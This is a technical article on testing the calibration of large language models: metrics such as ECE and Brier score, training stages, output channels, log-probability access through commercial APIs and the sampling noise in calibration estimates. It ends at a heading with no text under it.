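# Testing the calibration of a large language model part by part: pretraining, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and output heads

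## What calibration means and which parts of a language model can be tested

Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. A chat assistant writes its answers by drawing tokens from these probabilities one after another. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When a calibrated model gives many answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Confidence here means the number between 0 and 1 that a tester takes as the model's probability that an answer is right. Testers can get this number in several ways that can give different results, so a calibration result means little unless the reader knows which one the tester used.

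The idea comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier published his score for probability forecasts in 1950, and Allan Murphy split it into components in 1973, a history that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces. For neural networks the usual reference is Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

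where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No real system satisfies this exactly, and nobody could verify it from a finite set of questions anyway. Testers therefore work with approximations.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 480 are right, and 400 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 240 are right.

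A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical. This model produces one point at (0.6, 0.6), on the diagonal where confidence equals accuracy, and another at (0.9, 0.8), which is 0.1 below the diagonal and so indicates overconfidence. Real models spread their confidences over the whole range, so the tester sorts answers into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and plots one point per bin. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a bin with six looks the same as a bin with six hundred. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) addresses this by drawing two histograms of the confidences under the curve, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

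Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$ and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06.$$

(With real data the choice of bins and the size of the sample both distort the estimate.)

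The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It requires no bins, and a lower score is better. At confidence 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total over the 1,000 answers is 4.8 + 97.2 + 38.4 + 57.6 = 198, so the score is 0.198.

Calibration is different from accuracy, which here is 720 out of 1,000. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 reduces the ECE to zero without changing any of the model's answers. A weak model can also be calibrated. If it is right 30% of the time and its confidence is always 0.3, its ECE is zero.

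A model that gives the same 1,000 answers but assigns each a confidence of 0.72, its average accuracy, also has an ECE of zero. Its confidence doesn't help identify the 280 wrong answers, though. The model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its level. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, while the original model has an AUROC of 0.62.

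| The same 1,000 answers, with confidence set to | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 for every answer | 0.72 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

The constant model has a better ECE than the original but a worse Brier score. Murphy's decomposition explains why. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) gives it as a calibration term, minus a resolution term, plus an uncertainty term. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, so it is higher when a model's high-confidence answers are right more often than its other answers. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The original model's Brier score is 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198. The constant model's calibration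 and resolution terms are both zero, so its score is 0.2016. A model's Brier score can therefore fall because its resolution improves, even if its calibration does not.

The uncertainty term also makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between tests, since a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong can easily get a low score. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) recommends the skill score, which measures the improvement over a predictor that always outputs the base rate. In the example, the skill score is 1 − 0.198/0.2016, or just under 2%, even though the model's ECE looks respectable.

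The Brier score is still a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. A model therefore cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that ECE lacks this property, because a model can get an ECE of zero by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three measures together because an estimator can be calibrated on average and still fail to tell successes from failures.

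### How developers build a chat model

Most developers publish only a finished model. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole training sequence for its Olmo 3 family, including intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), which makes Olmo 3 convenient to follow through training.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developers train the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. They adjust its weights to lower the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Log loss is another proper loss, and the argument that pretraining favours calibration is based on this property. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens follows, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and then a phase on long documents. The result is the base model. The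 developers deliberately included some instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so a "base" model may have seen more than ordinary text.

Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) continues training with the same next-token loss on example instructions and responses. Preference tuning then trains the model towards responses that people or a judge prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps: SFT, then fitting a reward model that scores responses, then tuning the language model towards high scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

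Training stages and their order vary between models. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5, another open model, puts reinforcement learning before DPO, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses both model families because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

A released chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, a set of markers that divide the prompt into user and assistant turns. The template is part of the prompt and does not change the model's weights. Base models usually get plain text, so comparing a base model with a chat model changes both the model and the prompt format unless both are given the same format.

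### How the network produces a probability

Inside the network, an embedding table turns each input token into a vector. A stack of layers updates these vectors; in each layer, attention moves information between positions and a feedforward block transforms the result. The vector at a given position and depth is a hidden state. After the last layer the network normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by one more matrix, the output layer (also called the unembedding or language-model head). This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. Softmax turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

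$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the letters A to D have logits 3, 1, 0 and 0, and every other token has negligible probability. At $T = 1$ the model gives A a probability of 0.81. At $T = 2$ this falls to 0.55 and the other letters become more likely. A remains the most likely answer because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Changing the temperature can therefore improve or worsen calibration without changing the accuracy of the top answer.

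### What a tester can score

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that the standard calibration metrics require only two inputs per example, a confidence and a judgement of correctness. A part of a language model can therefore have a calibration score only if it produces a probability for an outcome that someone can observe.

A training stage such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights but doesn't produce probabilities that can be scored. The only way to test it is to score the checkpoints from before and after the stage with everything else equal, including the questions, the prompt and the method of reading confidence. The difference between the two scores reflects the effect of the stage only to the extent that everything else was equal.

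The chat template is the easiest thing to get wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests three versions of each of six models: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. Comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of post-training, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the template.

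Comparisons between successive public checkpoints are also observational, because the training stages differ in data and length as well as in objective. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of one training objective. To isolate it, researchers have to do some of the training themselves. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for instruction tuning in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They started from one base model, LLaMA-7B, and cut two instruction datasets to the same size before comparing their effects. For pretraining they used Pythia, a suite of eight model sizes all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 saved checkpoints per size.

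Even a clean comparison of calibration should also report accuracy. Suppose tuning leaves every confidence in the worked example unchanged but raises the number of right answers in the 0.9 group from 480 to 540. ECE then falls from 0.06 to zero. The stage has improved calibration in the ordinary sense, but only by making the model more accurate.

Output channels are simpler to test because a tester can score each one directly on a single checkpoint. On a multiple-choice question, the softmax gives an option probability for each answer letter. For free-form answers, the tester can sample many responses, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the semantic confidence. If seven of ten samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia, the semantic confidence is 0.7. A tester can also show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability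 of the token "True", which is called P(True). The prompt can also ask the model to write its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains in the prompt that 25 amounts to random guessing among four options. A tester can also score words after mapping them to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense place seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", at equal steps between 0 and 1. Hedging in ordinary prose has no such scale, so it cannot be used to compute ECE or a Brier score.

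A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the percentages it writes are badly calibrated, or the reverse, so good calibration on one channel does not imply good calibration on another.

The internal parts of the network can't be tested for calibration on their own, because they don't assign probabilities to events. Attention weights are mixing proportions, even though they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 as probabilities do. Embeddings and hidden states are vectors. Testing any of these requires attaching a readout that turns them into predictions, and the score then describes the readout and the layer together.

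One readout, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to its inner states. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, take the hidden state after each layer, normalise it, multiply it by the unembedding matrix and compute accuracy and ECE as if the network ended there. The model was not trained to have its inner states read this way, so the resulting probabilities can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers (*The Latin Substrate*, 2026). *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. A high ECE at layer 10 may therefore result more from applying the unembedding matrix there than from the layer itself.

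The alternative is a probe, a small predictor that researchers train on hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. It can be trained to predict whether one answer was right or, as in one variant from *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the share of right answers over 50 samples of the same question. Here too, the design of the readout affects the score. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared probes that condense the same model's hidden states in different ways. Two designs had matching discrimination, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was far better calibrated.

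The table applies the rule to each part. The reward model has its own row because it yields a probability, unlike the tuning stage that uses it. The difference between its scores for two responses converts into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other.

| Part | Probability | Outcome it is compared with | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None of its own; next-token or option probabilities from successive checkpoints | The token that really follows, or the correct option | Does calibration improve as pretraining goes on? |
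| Supervised instruction tuning | None of its own; the same confidence before and after | Whether the answer is right | Does training on example responses move confidence away from accuracy? |
| Preference tuning and reinforcement learning | None of its own; the same confidence before and after | Whether the answer is right | Does training for preferred or rewarded responses do so? |
| Reward model | Chance that a judge prefers one response to another | The judge's choice | Do predicted preferences match real ones in frequency? |
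| Chat template | None of its own; the same checkpoint with and without the template | Whether the answer is right | How much miscalibration comes from the prompt format? |
| Output layer with softmax | Token or option probability | The next token, or the correct option | Are the model's own probabilities usable as they stand, or after a change of temperature? |
| Sampled answers | Semantic confidence | Whether the most frequent meaning is right | Does agreement among samples match accuracy? |
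| P(True) | Probability of the token "True" | Whether the proposed answer is right | Can the model's token probabilities grade a given answer? |
| Stated confidence | The written percentage, or a number assigned to a phrase | Whether the answer is right | Can a user take the written figure at face value? |
| Added head or probe | The output of the added predictor | Whether the answer is right | Can a small predictor turn hidden states into a calibrated confidence? |
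| Embeddings, attention layers, inner hidden states | None until a tester attaches a readout | Whether the readout's answer or prediction is right | What can this readout recover at this depth? |

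## Choosing the confidence, the questions and the score

Two testers can correctly compute calibration errors that differ by a factor of two for the same model on the same questions, because they chose different ways to measure calibration.

### Access to the model

The first limit is what the developer gives out.

| Access | Confidences a tester can compute | What the tester can test |
|---|---|---|
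| Weights and intermediate checkpoints | All of them, at every saved stage | Training stages, chat template, output layer, inner layers, probes |
| Weights of a finished model | All of them, for that model | The same parts except the training stages |
| Token probabilities through an interface | Option probability, P(True), stated and semantic confidence | Output probabilities as the company serves them, and the text channels |
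| Text only | Stated and semantic confidence | The text channels |

Only the first row supports a test of an individual training stage. A tester who has only a base model and its chat version can measure the overall effect of post-training but not the effect of each stage.

The method in the third row now works with fewer models. Interfaces return token probabilities as their natural logarithms, called log probabilities or "logprobs". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide from October 2026, requires customers to drop the request for log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept that setting, so customers can't request log probabilities from them. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept it, which implies that they still return log probabilities, though the guide doesn't confirm it. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, Grok 4.20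 and newer models don't support log probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability field as always empty in the interface Anthropic runs for software written for OpenAI's models.

Google added log probabilities to Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on the company's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. About a year later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported on Google's developer forum that these two models returned none, and a reply confirmed that this was intended for all 3.X models. The same user still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google (2026) had set October 16, 2026 as that model's retirement date. The change can also come without warning, which could disrupt a study in progress. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs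 disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user describes requests that had worked until that day and then failed.

The xAI and Anthropic APIs ignore a request for log probabilities without returning an error, so the problem is easy to miss. A script that fills in missing log probabilities with 0 will then record a confidence of exactly 1 for every answer, because $e^0 = 1$.

Partial access to log probabilities also causes problems. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of several GPT-5 models found that they could get the log probability of the token the model had chosen, but that asking for two or more alternatives often produced a server error. Without the alternatives, a tester who sees the probability of B can't see those of A, C and D. One of the users later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user got an empty list after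 forcing the output into a fixed format, which is a natural way to get a clean answer letter.

If log probabilities are available only with reasoning off, the result describes the model in that mode and may not hold with reasoning on. If the tester can see only the model's text, they can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers B in 75 of 100 runs, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/100}$, or about 0.04. This takes a hundred calls per question. For a reasoning model, it measures how often the reasoning ends at B, which is a different quantity from the probability of the letter B at one step.

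### Full vocabulary or letters only

Suppose a chat model reads a four-option question. At the position where its reply begins, it gives B a probability of 0.30, the other three letters 0.10 together, and ordinary words such as "The" or "Sure" the remaining 0.60. Over the full vocabulary, its confidence in B is 0.30. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* instead divides by the total for the letters:

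$$\hat{p}_B = \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)+\pi(B)+\pi(C)+\pi(D)} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75,$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for each token.

This choice can change whether the model is judged underconfident or overconfident. If the letter to which the model gives the highest probability is right on 60% of such questions, the model is underconfident by 0.30 on the first reading and overconfident by 0.15 on the second.

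The full-vocabulary figure is right when the tester cares about the next token itself, for example when they draw one token, mark anything except the correct letter as wrong, and want to know how often the model will pass. The letter-restricted figure is right when software forces the output to be one of the letters. Testers also use it to estimate how likely the model is to give each option, but this assumes that the 0.60 on ordinary words would end up divided among the options in the same proportions as the 0.40 on letters. That assumption fails if, for example, most replies that begin with an ordinary word go on to give C, as in "The answer is C". C is then the model's usual answer, and the 0.75 on B is misleading.

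The problem is worse for chat models, because they tend to open with words like "Certainly" or "Sure", as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note. Comparing them with a base model over the full vocabulary would then partly measure how each model begins its replies. The tester can reduce the problem by telling the model to answer with a single letter, as *Restoring Calibration* does, or by supplying the words "The answer is" and reading the token that follows. It also helps to report the total probability on the letters, because a total of 0.40, for example, means that the letter-restricted figure ignores 60% of the distribution.

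Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list two further decisions that change the measured confidence. The first is which tokens count as the answer. "B" and "B" with a space before it are usually different tokens, so a tester who reads only one misses the probability assigned to the other. The second is how to treat length. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.8 each, the probability of writing it is $0.8^3 = 0.51$, while the length-normalised score, the cube root of that product, is 0.8. Normalisation makes long and short answers easier to compare, but the resulting score is not the probability of writing the answer and is not guaranteed to match accuracy.

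### The top answer or all the options

A tester who has a probability for each option can score only the model's chosen answer or score every option as a separate prediction. Suppose the model answers 1,000 four-option questions, each time giving 0.85 to its top option and 0.05 to each of the others, and the top option is right 70% of the time. Scoring only the top answer gives an ECE of 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

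Scoring all options turns the 1,000 questions into 4,000 predictions. A quarter of them have confidence 0.85 and are right 70% of the time. The other three quarters have confidence 0.05, and they are right 10% of the time, because the 300 correct answers that the model missed are spread over 3,000 rejected options. So

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\times|0.70-0.85| + \tfrac{3}{4}\times|0.10-0.05| = 0.0375 + 0.0375 = 0.075.$$

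The model and its answers are the same, yet the error is half as large. With ten options, the same pattern (0.85 on the top one and the rest shared equally) gives 0.03. The Brier score changes as well:

| The same 1,000 questions | Top answer | All four options |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions scored | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Brier score | 0.233 | 0.128 |

Halving a published ECE doesn't convert it between the top-answer and all-option versions. Suppose a model gives its options 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and they turn out right 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. Its top-answer ECE is zero and its all-option ECE is 0.05. Top-answer ECE suits cases where a user sees only the chosen answer, and all-option ECE suits someone who needs the whole distribution, for instance to decide whether to check the second choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use all options in their comparison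 of base and chat models, so their ECE values shouldn't go in a table beside top-answer values from other papers.

A third variant, classwise error, computes the gaps separately for each letter and averages them. Pooling all options can hide a preference for a letter. If a model gives 0.4 to A on some questions and 0.4 to D on equally many others, and A is right 30% of the time and D 50%, the pooled accuracy is 40% and the pooled error is zero, while the classwise error is 0.1. *Restoring Calibration* reports both classwise and top-answer error.

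Papers also define ECE differently. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so the gap of 0.15 above would count as 0.0225. It also reports ECE-t, which is calculated after fitting one temperature to the confidences and therefore excludes any error that a single temperature can remove.

### Sample size and bins

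A perfectly calibrated model doesn't get an ECE of zero on a finite test. Take 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins, so that each bin holds $n = 100$. In a bin where the true probability is $p$, the share of right answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.05 in the middle of the range. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps above and below the diagonal can't cancel. For a roughly normal quantity with mean zero, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times the standard deviation. When $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ averages $\pi/8 \approx 0.39$. With $M$ bins and $N$ answers, this gives

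$$E[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\times\frac{\pi}{8}\times\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}} \approx 0.31\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}},$$

or 0.031 for ten bins and 1,000 answers. With 100 answers it's about 0.10. Getting it down to 0.01 takes nearly 10,000 answers. Using 15 bins instead of ten raises the figure for 1,000 answers to 0.038, so a paper with finer bins will tend to report a larger error for the same model.

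The floor also depends on the confidences. If all 1,000 answers had confidence 0.95, the floor would be only about 0.006, because outcomes vary less when they are nearly certain. So it's best to estimate the floor by simulation for each model. The tester treats the model's confidences as true, draws artificial outcomes from them (an answer at 0.9 comes out right with probability 0.9), computes ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the observed ECE lies well within the simulated range, the test provides no evidence of miscalibration.

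A bootstrap interval shows roughly how much the score would vary with another set of questions. To compute it, the tester draws 1,000 answers with replacement from the original 1,000, recomputes the score, repeats this many times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE, and resampling increases the bias by adding a second layer of random variation. For the perfectly calibrated model, the resampled ECEs average about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.031 = 0.044$. The interval will practically never include zero, even for that model, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of miscalibration.

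The bootstrap is more useful for differences. In a paired bootstrap, the tester resamples questions, keeps both checkpoints' answers to each drawn question, and computes the difference in ECE for each resample. With all-option scoring, a question's four options have to stay together because they aren't independent. Subtraction cancels part of the bias, but less of it if one checkpoint's confidences are bunched near 1 and the other's are spread out. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used 1,000 resamples to test whether presenting an answer as the model's own worsens calibration. In three of their 18 comparisons, the Brier difference was statistically significant but the ECE difference was not. This is plausible because each answer has its own Brier contribution, which allows a direct paired test, whereas ECE exists only for the whole set.

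Fewer, wider bins reduce the noise but can hide errors. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 answers at confidence 0.81, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.89, of which 40 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE, even though every confidence in it is off by 0.09.

Adaptive bins are set so that each holds the same number of answers, which helps when confidences cluster. If 900 of 1,000 answers have confidence above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put those 900 into one bin and spread the other 100 over nine. Adaptive bins divide the crowded region more finely, but they can't split a large group of answers with identical confidence, and they still have a noise floor.

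Smooth ECE does away with bins. For each answer $i$ with confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, the tester takes the signed error $y_i - c_i$ and spreads it over nearby confidence levels with a bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$. The score is the total size of the smoothed error:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt.$$

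A small change in one confidence now changes the score only slightly, whereas with bins it can move an answer into a different bin. The width $\sigma$ still affects the score, as the number of bins does, but the tester doesn't have to choose it, because the usual rule sets $\sigma$ equal to the calibration error measured with that $\sigma$. Chance errors still affect the score on a small sample.

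Even with these repairs, ECE is not a proper score, because a model can still reach zero by giving every answer the same confidence. The Brier score therefore belongs in the same table. Its standard error is easy to compute because the score is an average over answers.

### Comparing checkpoints fairly

Keeping the questions and the prompt the same for both checkpoints also means keeping the same order of options and the same solved examples, if there are any. If the base model gets five solved examples to help it pick up the format and the chat model gets none because it doesn't need them, the prompt differs as well as the model.

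The size of the prompt effect is hard to predict. Xia and colleagues tested 12 tuned models with four prompt styles on four question-answering datasets, and no method of estimating confidence was best across all the combinations. They also note that an earlier study used one prompt style for its own method and another for the stated-confidence baseline, so its comparison may partly reflect the difference in prompts.

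The results of Xia and colleagues also show why accuracy has to be reported alongside calibration. The ECE of both the models' own probabilities and their stated percentages fell as accuracy rose. Xia and colleagues link this to earlier findings that such confidences stay within a narrow range however hard the questions are. A later checkpoint may therefore have a lower ECE only because it answers more questions correctly. Reporting the average confidence as well helps readers judge whether this is the case, because if the average hasn't changed, training has probably not changed how the model assigns confidence.

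Temperature is the easiest thing to hold fixed with open weights, but commercial interfaces don't always apply the value requested. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the service accepts a temperature setting in thinking mode without an error but ignores it. Anthropic's compatibility interface caps values above 1 at 1, and for Claude 4.7 and later models it rejects values below 1. A tester who requests a temperature of 0.7 from several services may therefore get samples at 0.7 from only some of them.

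Contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the training data, can make calibration look better than it is. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.15 on new questions, but has memorised 300 of the 1,000 in the test and answers those correctly with confidence near 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is almost zero on the memorised questions, so ECE falls to about 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. Later checkpoints have been trained on more text and may have memorised more questions, so this effect can be mistaken for a gradual improvement in calibration during training. If the training text is public, the tester can search it for the questions. For closed models, it is safer to use questions written after the training data ends. Rewording the questions or shuffling the options gives a partial check, since a model that relies on memory should be less accurate on the changed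 versions.

### The case for reporting calibration in every evaluation

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that researchers already have adequate methods and mostly don't use them. They looked through the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks and none reports calibration, although OpenAI reported it for GPT-4.

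They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, a user knows which answers to check, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two models. They add that researchers also depend on confidence when they use one model to judge another's answers, generate training data with a model, or select examples by how unsure a model is. They propose adding a calibration column to every results table and the major leaderboards. Reviewers would treat its absence as a gap in method, comparable to leaving out basic training settings. They think this could begin immediately, since multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong.

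That seems right for open-weight models. It's harder for the newest commercial ones, because a benchmark can only mark the answers and the confidence has to come from the model. GPT-6 Astra and recent Grok models don't provide token probabilities, so the column would have to use stated confidence or repeated sampling. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense themselves describe stated confidence as sensitive to the wording of the prompt and not standardised across benchmarks. A leaderboard that listed one model's letter probabilities beside another's written percentages would rank them on different quantities, so the column would need the same confidence channel and scoring basis for every model. Small benchmarks are also a problem, because the noise floor is about 0.10 at 100 questions.

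This position paper acknowledges that it reports no new experiments, that its survey of nine reports is an illustration and may have missed isolated cases, and that its concrete proposals cover tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong. For open-ended writing, researchers haven't agreed on what should count as the confidence or as a correct answer. The paper also warns that a score on the final answer misses confident mistakes midway through a reasoning trace, and that standard metrics won't detect an automated system's very rare actions.

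## Testing a pretrained model on next tokens and multiple-choice answers

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token, so the most direct calibration test of a base model scores it on those predictions. Zhu and colleagues ran this test and two others closer to the questions people ask.

### Three tests of a base model

For the next-token test, the tester takes text held out of training and picks a random position in each passage. The model reads everything before that position. Its most probable next token is its answer, and that token's probability is its confidence. The answer is right if it matches the token that follows in the text. Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 samples from the held-out parts of the Pile, the large collection of English text used to train the Pythia models. With that many samples, the noise floor of ECE with ten bins is only about 0.003.

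Most tokens in ordinary text depend more on grammar and phrasing than on knowledge, so the named-entity test scores only names, such as those of people and places. Zhu and colleagues took 100,000 samples from T-REx, a set of Wikipedia texts with the entities marked. They scored only the first token of each name, because a model that gets it right will probably complete the rest. The first token is only a rough proxy for the whole name, since "New" begins both New York and New Zealand. The Pile contains Wikipedia, so the models may have seen many of these passages in training.

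In the multiple-choice test, the prompt contains five solved questions followed by the new one, and ends where the answer letter belongs. The tester then reads the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. A base model needs the solved questions because it has not been trained to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

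Consider all the positions where a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, and suppose that token is right 60% of the time. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the expected log loss in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696.$$

At a confidence of 0.6, the expected loss would be $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$. Training to lower the loss therefore tends to correct the overconfidence. If the model were underconfident, training would tend to raise its confidence for the same reason.

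This only works if training can find a change that lowers those confidences without raising the loss elsewhere. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such changes are easy to find. One such change multiplies the probability of every response that exceeds some threshold by a common factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If the model's total probability on that group of responses differs from the group's share of real text, some factor will lower the loss. A model flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should therefore end training with only a small difference between the two. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* develops a related argument for the meaning of whole answers.

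Zucchet and Linderman (2026) derive a testable result in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*. Once training has reached a minimum of the loss, a model's average entropy equals its average log loss on the training data. Entropy here is the log loss the model would have if its own probabilities were true. The equality holds because multiplying the output layer by a constant scales every logit, as a change of temperature does, and at a minimum no small change of this kind can reduce the loss. In the example, a confidence of 0.7 gives an entropy of 0.611 but a log loss of 0.696, whereas at 0.6 both are 0.673. Zucchet and Linderman found that the equality holds in language models after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning. A model too small to fit its data well should therefore end up with more spread-out probabilities instead of becoming overconfident. Because the equality concerns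 averages, though, overconfidence on computer code could cancel underconfidence on news articles.

These arguments concern the text the model trained on. They also apply to new text if the training data is too large for the model to memorise and the new text resembles the training text. A model that trains many times on a small dataset can get nearly every training example right. It can then lower its training loss by raising its confidence towards 1, even if its accuracy on new examples has stopped improving.

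### Pythia's sizes and checkpoints

Zhu and colleagues tested all eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Next-token ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. Because the noise floor is so low, an ECE just under 0.1 would still be a real error, so this result supports only the claim that the models are fairly well calibrated. On named entities, larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated.

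On MMLU, every model scored only slightly above chance, yet ECE fell steadily as size increased. The larger models' confidences were also lower and fell within a narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of what they can't do. However, a model with near-chance accuracy can also get a low ECE by spreading its probability almost evenly over the four letters. For example, if two models are each right 26% of the time, have average confidences of 0.45 and 0.30, and are overconfident at every confidence level, their ECEs are 0.19 and 0.04. The second model's confidences may still be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

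Zhu and colleagues followed calibration through training in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using checkpoints at 256 and 512 steps and then at roughly doubling intervals up to step 143,000. Next-token accuracy and calibration both improved very early. After that, accuracy kept rising while ECE stayed at about the same low level, so a model can be calibrated long before it is good at prediction. On MMLU, accuracy barely changed, while ECE fell until the last checkpoint, when it rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason, but Pythia has no later checkpoints to test this.

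When the size comparison was repeated on four other model families, ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, FLAN-T5 and OPT, but the original LLaMA had outliers.

In a smaller controlled experiment, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages generated from formal grammars, which avoids some of the uncertainty about what natural text contains. Calibration error fell during pretraining, whether or not the training examples had labels describing their source.

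### Answer formats

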